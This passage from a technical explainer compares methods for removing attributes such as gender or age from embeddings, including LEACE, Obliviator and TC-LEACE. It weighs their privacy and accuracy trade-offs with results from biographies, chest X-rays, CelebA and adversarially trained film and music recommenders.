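LEACE kept nearly all of the quality, but gender could still be predicted almost perfectly, compared with 50% by guessing. The combined method hid gender slightly better than KRaM and lost half as much quality, so at least half of KRaM's loss was avoidable. Small differences in quality mean little, however. A milder version of the combined method scored 0.73, higher than the original embeddings, and KRaM's developers had reported a quality of only 0.48 for KRaM.

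The loss of accuracy was very different on two other data sets. One was the biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time. The other was a set of tweets labelled by dialect and sentiment, like those in the INLP experiment, where guessing the dialect is right half the time.

| Treatment | Biographies: gender | Biographies: profession | Tweets: dialect | Tweets: sentiment |
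|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 75.7% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| LEACE, then density matching | 55.9% | 65.5% | 57.2% | 70.2% |

FaRM and KRaM lost about two points of accuracy on the tweets but more than twenty on the biographies. The tweets were balanced by dialect and sentiment, so the unavoidable loss was probably small or zero. Men and women differ in their professions, which may explain some of the loss on the biographies. But the combined method was much more accurate there while hiding gender at least as well, so this difference can't explain all of the loss.

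The number of dimensions kept controls the trade-off between hiding the attribute and preserving accuracy. With 250 dimensions of the biography embeddings, the combined method left gender predictable with 59.7% accuracy and profession with 70.1%. Going from 150 dimensions to 50 lowered accuracy by less than two points for gender but by more than eleven for profession. A service that can tolerate a slight leak could preserve a lot of accuracy by removing fewer dimensions.

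### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, studied this trade-off throughout the process of erasure. Their method, Obliviator, measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n people, the estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n².

K contains the similarity between every pair of people's embeddings, L contains the similarity between their attributes, and H subtracts averages. The result is high if people with similar embeddings also tend to share the attribute. With a suitable kernel, the true value is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent.

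Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. Train a small neural network to produce new embeddings that have a low HSIC with the attribute but a high HSIC with the original embeddings and with those from the previous round. If task labels such as professions are available, the network also tries to keep a high HSIC with them.
2. Find functions of the new embeddings that correlate strongly with the information worth keeping and have no covariance with the attribute. Their values become the embeddings for the next round.

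The second step makes useful information easier for the next network to find and preserve. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without repeating these steps, erasure stopped improving before it was complete. Neural network probes did no better than chance on the output of a four-layer network, but a support vector machine, another type of classifier, still identified gender about 80% of the time.

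After each round, Akbari and colleagues plotted accuracy on the task against the best result from ten probes. Obliviator reduced the probes' accuracy to about chance on the biographies and on two sets of tweets, while the best competing method left it 8 to 14 points above chance. Obliviator also kept more task accuracy than its competitors at every level of leakage. At one intermediate point on a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, gender could be predicted with about 60% accuracy and profession with about 85%.

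The last part of the erasure was the slowest. With the original BERT embeddings and no profession labels, complete erasure took about eight minutes, and two thirds of that time was spent reducing the accuracy of gender prediction from 60% to chance. Task labels helped most in these late stages, when the remaining information about the attribute was most entangled with the task.

In another experiment, Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were related in a sample of tweets. They did not give Obliviator the sentiment labels.

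| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | After reducing dialect accuracy to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

The sad tweets had the opposite mix, so if the two sentiments were equally common, the base rates in the last row differed by 60 points. Complete erasure would then force an average error of at least 30% on tweets with the same mix. The actual error was 42%, so the base rates alone don't explain it. Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss of accuracy to the skewed sample, which misrepresents how dialect and sentiment are related. A film service that learns the relation between age and taste from an unrepresentative survey could likewise remove more information about taste than necessary.

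Akbari and colleagues also compared biography embeddings from four language models. The trade-off was about the same for GPT-2 as for BERT, while the more capable Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B kept more accuracy on professions as gender was erased. With profession labels, DeepSeek's embeddings lost only a little accuracy even when gender was completely erased. They conclude that the trade-off reflects how a particular model entangles gender and profession, and "not necessarily an inherent real-world link".

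This conclusion is right about the avoidable part of the loss, but the minimum set by the base rates is the same for every model. The loss can still be mild because classifiers make errors even when the attribute isn't hidden. A classifier that is wrong about 20% of men and 20% of women has errors that already total 40 points, which can be more than the minimum. The evidence that capability itself helps is also limited, because the two better models had larger embeddings (2,048 and 4,096 dimensions, compared with 768 for BERT and GPT-2) and all four models are small by current standards. No one has yet shown that larger or better recommenders separate age from taste in the same way.

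## Removing only what the preference does not already reveal

The erasure methods described so far try to make older and younger users look alike as whole groups. If older users like classic films more often, this goal conflicts with predicting who likes classics. An alternative is to compare older fans of classics with younger fans, and older non-fans with younger non-fans, and remove only the age differences within each comparison. The embedding may still reveal age, but only as far as the preference itself does.

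*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory of this goal for linear erasure and presents a version of LEACE that meets it. The intended users are hospitals that share X-ray embeddings for an agreed task, such as detecting one disease, and want to hide other facts about their patients. The mathematics also applies to films if we treat a preference as the task and age as the fact to hide.

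### What a known preference says about age

In the earlier example, 60% of older users and 20% of younger users like classic films. Someone who knows only each person's taste can guess who is older by ranking the fans first. If we draw one older and one younger user at random, there are three possibilities:

- The older one is a fan and the younger one is not (0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of pairs). The ranking is right.
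- Both have the same taste (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%). This is a tie, which counts as half right.
- The younger one is a fan and the older one is not (0.4 × 0.2 = 8%). The ranking is wrong.

The AUC for age is therefore 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. In general it is ½ + |β|/2, where β is the difference between the two base rates, here 0.4.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, call guesses like this "imputation", since they rely on known correlations and need no access to a model. On two data sets, most of the existing attacks they tested did no better than imputation. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call what such a guess reveals "fundamental leakage", because anyone who receives a correct prediction of the preference can make the same guess.

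Conditional leakage is whatever the embedding reveals about age beyond what the preference already reveals. To measure it, He and colleagues calculate a probe's AUC for age separately among people who have the preference and people who don't, then average the two, weighting each by its number of older-younger pairs. They prove that if an embedding has no conditional leakage, no probe can exceed the AUC of the preference alone. In the example, a probe AUC above 0.70 therefore means there is conditional leakage, but an AUC below 0.70 doesn't rule it out.

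The four numbers that LEACE left for this population show why: 0.4 for older fans, 0.8 for younger fans, −0.6 for older non-fans and −0.2 for younger non-fans. Ranking all users from lowest to highest gives an AUC for age of only 0.52. But among both fans and non-fans, every older user has a lower number than every younger user, so the conditional AUC is 1.

*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) relied on the weaker check. Its system sends embeddings of images and speech over a noisy channel. In one test, the system had to detect whether a face was smiling while hiding the person's gender. A probe identified gender 54.8% of the time, compared with 58.0% for a guess from the smile label alone. This comparison can't establish the paper's conclusion that the embedding revealed no more about gender than the task prediction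 did, though the conclusion may be right.

### Splitting the covariance with age

We can use the law of total covariance to split the covariance that LEACE removes into the average covariance within subgroups of the population plus the covariance between the subgroups' averages.

Let q be the share of users who like classics. Among fans, let c₁ be the covariance between the embedding and age, μ₁ the average embedding and ρ₁ the share of older users. Let c₀, μ₀ and ρ₀ be the same quantities among non-fans. Then

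Cov(embedding, age) = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

The first two terms are the age differences among people with the same taste. The last term exists only because fans and non-fans differ in both embedding and age.

If the two age groups are equally large, q is 0.4, and older users make up 75% of fans and 33% of non-fans. For an embedding with one dimension for age group (1 for older, 0 for younger) and one for taste (1 for fans, 0 for others), the split is as follows:

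| Dimension | Covariance with age | Among people with the same taste | Carried by the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.042 |
| Taste for classics | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |

The taste dimension covaries with age only through the preference. LEACE works with the total covariance, so it must also change this dimension. An eraser that targeted only the third column would leave it unchanged.

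### Why an embedding cannot meet both goals

He and colleagues prove that if a preference and an attribute are associated, no embedding that still contains a linear signal of the preference can hide the attribute from linear predictors both overall and among people with the same preference.

Suppose a weighted sum of the embedding's dimensions averages g₁ for fans and g₀ for non-fans, whatever their age. Since 60% of older users and 20% of younger users are fans, the sum averages 0.6g₁ + 0.4g₀ for older users and 0.2g₁ + 0.8g₀ for younger users, a difference of 0.4(g₁ − g₀). Linear guardedness over the whole population requires this difference to be zero, so g₁ must equal g₀, and the sum no longer separates fans from non-fans. Under linear guardedness, any sum that does separate them must therefore have different averages for older and younger people with the same taste.

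SPLINCE preserves the embedding's covariance with the preference, so the embedding necessarily keeps some information about age among people with the same taste.

Erasers that aim for full independence face the same conflict. When the service paired ten older with ten younger users to hide their ages, four older fans had to share embeddings with four younger non-fans. An observer who sees only one of these four embeddings learns nothing about age, but one who also knows that the person likes classics can infer that the person is older. Hiding age perfectly in the embedding alone therefore reveals it to anyone who also knows the preference.

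LEACE can leave conditional leakage even when age and the preference are unrelated. It removes only one direction, but the age difference may lie along one direction among fans and a different one among non-fans.

### Predicting the cost of global erasure

We can use the same reasoning to predict which comparisons LEACE damages. Suppose that fans of classics score 2 standard deviations higher than non-fans in both age groups, and that the score is otherwise unrelated to age. The average older user then scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 standard deviations higher than the average younger user. LEACE has to close this gap, so it shifts older users' scores down by 0.8 relative to younger users'.

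He and colleagues turn this into a formula by assuming that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group. If fans and non-fans are Δ standard deviations apart, a fan outranks a non-fan of the same age group with probability Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After LEACE, an older fan outranks a younger non-fan with probability Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2), and a younger fan outranks an older non-fan with probability Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2).

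| Fan and non-fan | Share of pairs | AUC before | AUC after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same age group | 42% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Older fan, younger non-fan | 50% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Younger fan, older non-fan | 8% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The pairs that fit the usual pattern lose the most and are the most common kind of mixed pair. The same shift would push classics down older users' lists and up younger users' lists when a recommender ranks films for one user rather than users for one film.

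An analyst can make this prediction before erasing anything, using only the two base rates (the shares of older users among fans and among non-fans) and the AUC for the preference within each age group.

### TC-LEACE

The eraser that He and colleagues propose is Task-Conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE. To fit it, the analyst needs a sample of users for whom she knows both the age group and the preference, each as a yes-or-no label. It works as follows:

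1. Calculate the average embedding and the whitening matrix from the whole sample, as for LEACE.
2. Among fans only, calculate the covariance between age and each dimension. This gives the direction c₁, which is also the direction from the average younger fan to the average older fan.
3. Do the same among non-fans to get c₀.
4. Whiten both directions and find the space they span. This space has two dimensions, or one if the directions are parallel.
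5. Subtract the part of each embedding that lies in this space, in the same way as LEACE does for its single direction.

Once the analyst has fitted the map, she can apply it to every user without knowing their age or taste. The system by Eid and colleagues also erases separately for each task label, but it fits one LEACE projection per label while training the encoder, and has to predict the label to choose which projection to apply.

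In the example with one dimension for age and one for taste, both directions point along the age dimension. TC-LEACE leaves the taste dimension unchanged and sets the age dimension to the share of older users in each group, 0.75 for every fan and 0.33 for every non-fan. All fans now share one embedding, and all non-fans share another. The embedding predicts taste perfectly, and its AUC for age is 0.70, the same as for the preference alone.

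On the data used to fit the map, TC-LEACE guarantees that older and younger fans have the same average embedding, and likewise for non-fans. Among people with the same taste, no linear probe can then predict age better than a constant guess. Of all linear maps that achieve this, TC-LEACE changes the embeddings least. Their remaining covariance with age is ρ₁ − ρ₀ times their covariance with the preference.

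TC-LEACE doesn't protect against nonlinear probes, and its linear guarantee holds only approximately for new users. It can also remove part of the preference if, after whitening, the direction that separates fans from non-fans overlaps with c₁ or c₀.

### The chest X-ray test

He and colleagues first tested TC-LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the two were very strongly associated. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, and predicting the tube from the diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.886. The 768-dimensional embeddings came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

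| AUC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the drop in linear probe performance that LEACE caused, with about the same conditional leakage. Auditing all images together would have been misleading. LEACE would have passed, because its score of 0.804 is below the 0.886 obtained from the diagnosis alone, and TC-LEACE would have appeared leakier.

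On images without any tube, the linear probe's AUC for a collapsed lung was 0.886 originally, 0.808 after LEACE and 0.854 after TC-LEACE. The gain therefore didn't come only from letting the classifier use tubes as a clue to the diagnosis.

As the theory predicts, 73% of LEACE's linear loss came from comparing images with a tube to images without one. The predicted value for this part of the loss, 0.146, was higher than the true value of 0.128 because LEACE equalises the averages only approximately on new images.

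The neural network lost little with either method, so the choice between them matters mainly for models that read the embedding linearly, such as a recommender that compares users and films by the dot product.

Neither method gave strong privacy, since a conditional AUC of 0.77 is well above chance. Part of the remaining leakage occurred because only about 100 images in each fitting sample showed a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions accurately. When the researchers fitted the erasers on the same embeddings that they released in a follow-up analysis, the linear probe's AUC fell to 0.50 and 0.48 in the two diagnosis groups with TC-LEACE, compared with 0.56 and 0.53 with LEACE. A neural network still reached 0.66 with TC-LEACE and 0.74 with LEACE.

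With two other image models, TC-LEACE again avoided about three quarters of the linear loss, but conditional AUC was 0.02 to 0.03 higher than with LEACE. The increase was within the generous margin of 0.0785 that the researchers had set in advance.

They also tested orthogonalization, a method that predicts each dimension from the attribute and keeps only the remainder. It made conditional leakage worse, raising a neural network's AUC from 0.877 to 0.944 on the RAD-DINO embeddings. This can happen in the film example too, where an embedding that contains only the taste for classics has no conditional leakage. Orthogonalization would turn that embedding into the same four numbers that LEACE left, which would add each user's age to it.

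### The face-attribute test

The X-rays provided only one pair of task and attribute. To see how the results depend on the strength of the association between the two, He and colleagues used CelebA, which contains about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. They tested 85 pairs, such as smiling as the task and high cheekbones as the attribute to hide, with embeddings from four image models. The table shows how TC-LEACE changed the linear probe's loss compared with LEACE, counting only comparisons between people who differ in the hidden attribute.

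| Association | Pairs | Average size of β | Change in AUC loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 29 | 0.013 | +0.0003 to +0.0009 |
| Medium | 28 | 0.063 | close to 0 |
| Strong | 28 | 0.226 | −0.020 to −0.022 |

Where the association was strong, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of this loss. Where it was weak, there was almost no loss to avoid, and TC-LEACE did slightly worse, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one.

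The researchers planned to test whether TC-LEACE reduced the loss on average over all 85 pairs. The p-values for the four models were between 0.014 and 0.039, but correcting for twelve planned tests raised them to between 0.056 and 0.109, so the hypothesis was not supported. The theory predicts a gain only under strong association, and most of these pairs were weakly associated, so this result is only weak evidence against the method. But the evidence that it works for strong associations then comes from an unplanned breakdown of the results and the single X-ray pair.

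On the same data, LEACE's loss was highly predictable from the original embeddings alone. The predictions were off by about 0.003 on average and explained 92% to 96% of the variation in loss between pairs. Both methods protected privacy poorly. LEACE left at least 91% of the original conditional leakage, and TC-LEACE lowered the conditional AUC by less than 0.01 more than LEACE did.

TC-LEACE probably makes little difference for many film preferences. A film that 30% of women and 20% of men choose has a β of 0.1, which would count as medium here. The method should help more with broad tastes that differ strongly between groups, such as the preference for classics in the 60% and 20% example.

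### Matching whole distributions

TC-LEACE equalises only averages. A stricter goal is for older and younger people with the same preference to have the same distribution of embeddings. Any classifier that uses these embeddings then has the same error rate for older and younger fans, and likewise for non-fans, which fairness researchers call equalized odds. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), Zhao and colleagues pursued this goal with one adversary (an opposing network trained to predict the attribute) for each outcome. They also proved that the rate of "yes" answers from such a classifier can't differ more between the groups than the base rates do.

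*Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025) uses a related measure for recommenders, checking whether users with similar interests get equal recommendation opportunities regardless of group. *Beyond Parity* notes that this kind of criterion allows for real differences between groups.

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared the two goals directly on five tabular datasets of personal data, with sex, race or the racial make-up of an area as the attribute. To widen the difference in base rates, they removed half of the positive examples from the group with the lower rate. They then trained networks to match either whole groups or only people with the same outcome. The table gives the AUC for predicting the outcome, followed by the AUC of the best probe for the attribute among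 people with the same outcome.

| Data set | Original | Whole groups matched | Matched within outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.89, 0.99 | 0.79, 0.85 | 0.86, 0.55 |
| Dutch | 0.90, 0.77 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.89, 0.56 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.85, 0.57 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.69 | 0.75, 0.53 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.71, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.63 | 0.69, 0.54 |

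Matching within outcomes reduced performance by at most 0.03, compared with 0.07 to 0.19 for matching whole groups. On three of the five data sets, matching whole groups also increased the leakage within outcomes, as expected from the theory of conditional leakage. On two chest X-ray tasks, both kinds of matching reduced performance by only about 0.01, but neither hid the patient's sex well.

Matching within outcomes is also more stable when base rates change. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones. The gap in positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19 with whole groups matched, while the gap in error rates fell from 0.05 to 0.03 with matching within outcomes. TC-LEACE should have the same advantage, since the averages of older and younger fans stay equal if classics merely gain more older fans of the same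 kind.

### What the conditional goal still costs

A yes-or-no preference does not record how much someone likes something. Suppose older fans of classics like them more than younger fans do. A conditional eraser would remove this information because it differs by age among people with the same recorded preference, even though it would help to rank films. Parikh and colleagues raise the same problem in medicine, where patients with the same diagnosis can differ in how ill they are.

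They also point out that the conditional goal conflicts with calibration, which requires a score to mean the same probability in every group. Suppose an embedding is twice as common among fans of classics as among non-fans, in both age groups. Because classics are more popular with older users, an older user with this embedding has a 75% chance of liking them and a younger one has a 33% chance. A recommender that sees only the embedding must give both the same estimate, which is 57% if the age groups are equally large. It would rank classics too low for the older user and too high for the younger one. A recommender can also equalize error rates by making its predictions worse for the group that had the better ones.

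*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) proves that a predictor that fully meets the conditional goal can't do better than one that ignores the attribute. The proof assumes that the other inputs are unrelated to the attribute among people with the same outcome, and that every combination of outcome and attribute can occur. The conditional goal avoids the minimum error that base rates impose on global erasure, but under these assumptions it still gives up whatever age would add to the prediction.

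The main privacy objection is that age stays partly predictable by design. TC-LEACE would not help the sixty-year-old man who doesn't want an insurer to infer his age from his taste in musicals, because it allows that inference. Other traits may also remain exposed. Stadler and colleagues prove that when the input never determines the outcome with certainty, no useful representation can limit the leakage of every other attribute to what the outcome itself reveals. In their experiments on face photographs, hiding one attribute increased the leakage of another.

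Nonlinear methods with a conditional goal could address the leakage that TC-LEACE leaves, but they need access to training. For example, *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) adds a penalty while a network learns its features. The penalty works with continuous outcomes and attributes, such as a rating and an age in years, whereas TC-LEACE handles only two categories of each. He and colleagues say they don't offer a nonlinear eraser of this kind for finished embeddings.

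The need for both labels is another obstacle. Deng, Chen and colleagues avoided it for text in *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding* (2024) by having language models rewrite about 43,000 passages in male, female and neutral versions. They then trained the embeddings so that the male and female versions were equally far from the neutral one. A film service can't easily rewrite a user's viewing history as that of a younger person with the same tastes. It would have to rely on users who have disclosed their age, and might find few younger fans of classics among them.

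None of these experiments used recommender data, and a recommender has to serve many preferences at once. If the film analyst fits TC-LEACE with classics as the only permitted preference, the method treats every other age-related taste as leakage. For example, older fans of classics may like musicals more than younger fans do, and TC-LEACE would remove part of that taste.

If she instead compared only users who agree on ten yes-or-no tastes, she would have 1,024 combinations, most with few or none of her surveyed users. Each combination could also add a direction to remove, and her embedding has only a hundred dimensions. She therefore has to choose a short list of tastes to protect, and the eraser may damage the tastes she leaves out.

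## Training a recommender to hide the attribute

Erasers like LEACE and TC-LEACE work on finished embeddings. A service that controls its own training can instead train embeddings to predict people's choices while hiding their age. The usual method is adversarial training, in which a classifier learns to predict the attribute while the embeddings change to make its predictions worse. Newer methods often drop the classifier and match the distributions of embeddings across groups. Researchers have tested both approaches on film and music recommenders.

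### Adversarial training step by step

An adversarially trained recommender has the usual user and film embeddings, plus a small network that predicts age from the user embedding. This network is the adversary. Each training step works as follows:

1. From one user's embedding, predict which films the user chose and which age group the user belongs to.
2. Calculate the recommendation loss L_rec, which is high when the film predictions are wrong, and the adversary's loss L_adv, which is high when the age prediction is wrong.
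3. Adjust the film embeddings to reduce L_rec, and the adversary's weights to reduce L_adv.
4. Adjust the user embedding to reduce L_rec but increase L_adv.

The combined loss for the user embedding is therefore

L = L_rec − λ L_adv,

where the weight λ sets how much hiding age counts relative to predicting choices. At λ = 0 this is an ordinary recommender. In practice, a "gradient reversal layer" between the embedding and the adversary produces the minus sign. It passes the embedding on unchanged, but multiplies the gradient (the list of slopes that says how to adjust each number) by −λ on the way back.

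For example, suppose that an older user's embedding has two dimensions. Raising the first number slightly would reduce L_rec at a rate of 0.3, and raising the second would reduce it at a rate of 0.1. Raising the first number would also make the adversary more certain that she is older, which reduces L_adv at a rate of 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, the embedding changes like this:

| λ | Change in dimension 1 | Change in dimension 2 |
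|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| 0.5 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| 1 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The second dimension contains no information about age, so it trains normally at every weight λ. The first dimension trains more slowly at λ = 0.5, and at λ = 1 it moves in the direction that makes her recommendations worse.

The adversary can learn only from users whose age the service knows. If the recommender stores a separate embedding for each user, only those users' embeddings receive the reversed gradient, so the film analyst's survey of a few thousand people would leave most of her users unprotected. If a shared network computes the embeddings from viewing histories, training can also change the embeddings of users whose age is unknown, though the protection may be weaker for people outside the training set.

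### What the recommendation loss can and cannot keep

When the analyst set a dozen dimensions to zero, her procedure didn't measure the effect on recommendations. In adversarial training, every loss of useful information raises L_rec, and the next training steps can restore that information in another form. A taste for westerns that is unrelated to age doesn't help the adversary, so the recommender can keep it in full. The film embeddings train at the same time, so they can adapt if the taste moves to other dimensions.

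The recommendation loss also helps when age and taste are correlated. When the service hid age by giving older and younger users the same embeddings, pairing them by taste caused fewer errors than pairing them at random. Both pairings hide age equally well, so L_adv is the same, but pairing by taste gives a lower L_rec.

In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how much the recommendation loss helps preserve recommendation quality. They hid gender by matching distributions rather than with an adversary, but they combined hiding and recommending in a similar way. On MovieLens-1M, an ordinary neural recommender had an NDCG of 5.4%. Hiding gender reduced this to 4.7% with the recommendation loss and to 2.9% without it. The recommendation loss therefore prevented most of the drop in NDCG, and it did not weaken the protection, since the attacker's balanced accuracy was 50% in both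 cases.

It can't prevent all of the damage, however. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018), an early application of adversarial training to recommenders, proves that sufficiently good predictions must reveal any attribute that is related to people's choices. Let v be a user's choice, v̂ the prediction and d the user's age group. Then

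I(v̂; v) ≤ I(v̂; d) + H(v | d).

The left side is the information that the prediction contains about the choice. H(v | d) is the uncertainty about the choice that remains when we know the age group. If the prediction contains no information about age, I(v̂; d) is zero, so the prediction can contain at most H(v | d) bits of information about the choice. Suppose that 60% of older users and 20% of younger users like classics, and the groups are equally large. The choice then has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, of which 0.85 remain when we know the age group. A prediction that contains more than 0.85 bits about the choice must also contain information about age, and so must the embedding it comes from.

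The paper concludes that any meaningful recommender leaks the attribute, but the condition behind this conclusion holds only when predictions are nearly perfect. A classifier that is wrong about 10% of each group provides only about 0.51 bits. Zhao and Gordon's rule is stricter in this case. If the embedding is independent of age, the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 40 points. This classifier's add up to 20, so its embedding must still reveal age. Film recommenders are usually much less accurate than this classifier, so neither result can be used to work out how much accuracy a real one has to lose.

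### Early results on films and music

The 2018 paper also tested adversarial training on MovieLens-1M, to hide gender and age (in seven bands) together. Recommendation accuracy was measured by how often the last film each user watched, which was held back, appeared in the top ten. Always guessing the most common group gives a baseline accuracy of 71.7% for gender and 34.7% for age band.

| Dimensions | λ | Last film in top ten | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for age band |
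|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3.05% | 77.0% | 41.3% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.88% | 71.3% | 34.3% |
| 20 | 0 | 3.00% | 77.6% | 44.2% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2.04% | 71.5% | 34.0% |
| 50 | 0 | 2.65% | 77.8% | 44.9% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 2.22% | 72.2% | 34.6% |
| 50 | 1 | 2.22% | 86.0% | 70.3% |

With ten dimensions and λ = 0.1, the probe did no better than guessing, and the share of users whose last film appeared in the top ten fell from 3.05% to 2.88%. The difference is only ten of 6,040 users, so the true drop could be zero or much larger. With twenty dimensions and the same λ, the share fell by about a third. Plain accuracy is also a weak test of whether gender is hidden, since most of the users are men.

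In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) added an adversary for gender to a variational autoencoder. After training, they froze the recommender and trained a new attacker to predict gender from its embeddings. They measured the attacker's performance with balanced accuracy.

| Data | Recommender | Balanced accuracy for gender | NDCG at 10 |
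|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Ordinary, best training round | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Films | Ordinary, last training round | 69.3% | 59.1% |
| Films | Adversarial | 57.2% | 59.3% |
| Music | Ordinary, best training round | 71.7% | 21.1% |
| Music | Ordinary, last training round | 71.7% | 20.6% |
| Music | Adversarial | 60.9% | 20.6% |

The recommendations got worse, apparently because of overfitting rather than the adversary. Ganhör and colleagues chose the training round in which the adversary predicted gender least accurately, which was usually near the end. By then the ordinary recommender had also become worse from overfitting, and the two recommenders did not differ significantly. A service that needs the long training to hide gender would still give worse recommendations, and gender remained partly predictable.

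Escobedo and colleagues extended this design in 2024 to hide gender and age together, with a separately weighted adversary for each attribute. The age adversary predicts age as a number instead of an age band. The table shows its average error, converted to years, and the settings that hid age best.

| Data | Hidden attributes | Age error | Balanced accuracy for gender | NDCG at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
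| Films | None | 8.7 years | 69.8% | 62.7% |
| Films | Age | 10.3 years | 69.3% | 62.5% |
| Films | Age and gender | 10.3 years | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Music | None | 5.1 years | 67.0% | 47.5% |
| Music | Age | 5.2 years | 68.0% | 47.4% |
| Music | Age and gender | 5.3 years | 53.4% | 46.8% |

On the film data, the attacker's error in predicting age rose by about 18%. The attacker then had no advantage over always guessing the median age of 25, which would give an average error of about 10 years. Hiding age alone reduced NDCG by only 0.3%.

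On the music data, the error rose by only 2% to 3%, probably because there was little age information to remove. In another sample from the same music collection, Feng and colleagues found that an attacker choosing among three age bands was right only 33% to 34% of the time, even without protection. Escobedo and colleagues also suggest that the link between age and taste may be weaker in the music data.

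### Unstable training

Adversarial training can make an attribute easier to predict. In the 2018 test with 50 dimensions, increasing λ from 0.1 to 1 raised the probe's accuracy to 86.0% for gender and 70.3% for age, well above its accuracy on the ordinary recommender. The paper suggests that the learning rate may have been too high for training to settle.

For example, suppose older users have positive values in one dimension and younger users have negative ones. The reversed gradient lowers the older users' values and raises the younger users' values. If the steps are too large, the groups swap places instead of meeting in the middle. The adversary then misclassifies everyone, but a newly trained probe could identify every user's age group.

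The problem also occurs in later work. Escobedo and colleagues tried weights of up to 800, and gender became easier to predict again from about 600. When Feng and colleagues applied adversarial training to 130,046 users of the music service Last.fm, balanced accuracy in predicting gender rose from 71.6% to 98.2% with one recommender. In a separate test on films, they used a nearest-neighbour attacker, which predicts each user's age from the users with the most similar embeddings. Its balanced accuracy rose from 50.9% to 69.4%.

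A service can guard against this by training a new probe for each weight it tries and rejecting any version that leaks the attribute. This takes a lot of training. Escobedo and colleagues needed 36 combinations of weights to cover two attributes.

### Attackers stronger than the adversary

Even when training is stable, the adversary's score can make the embeddings look safer than they are. Ganhör and colleagues found that fresh attackers did better than the adversary, whatever the weight. On the film data, the adversary's score fell close to 50%, while the attackers' scores stayed clearly above that. One likely reason is that the adversary trains on embeddings that keep changing, whereas an attacker trains on the finished ones.

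An attacker can do even better with a different type of classifier. Li and colleagues included adversarial training in their comparison on two MovieLens data sets. A neural network attacker predicted gender with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.53, which suggests almost complete protection, but XGBoost, the tree-based classifier, reached 0.59 to 0.61 on the same embeddings. A stronger adversary might narrow this gap, but a service can't train against every classifier an attacker might use.

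### Matching the groups after training

Matching distributions avoids this dependence on one adversary, since no classifier can tell identical distributions apart. But it is hard to measure how close the distributions are, and to preserve information about taste while bringing them closer.

Li and colleagues' 2023 method reduces the maximum mean discrepancy between two groups' finished embeddings while penalising large changes to them. It kept the AUC for gender between 0.50 and 0.54 against both attackers. The reported NDCG improvement averaged 6.28%, but NDCG changed by less than 1% on the MovieLens data sets, so it's safer to say that the method preserved recommendation quality than that it improved it.

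Chen and colleagues extended the method to attributes with many groups. They compare each group with a sample of all users rather than comparing every pair of groups. For eight countries, this takes eight comparisons instead of 28.

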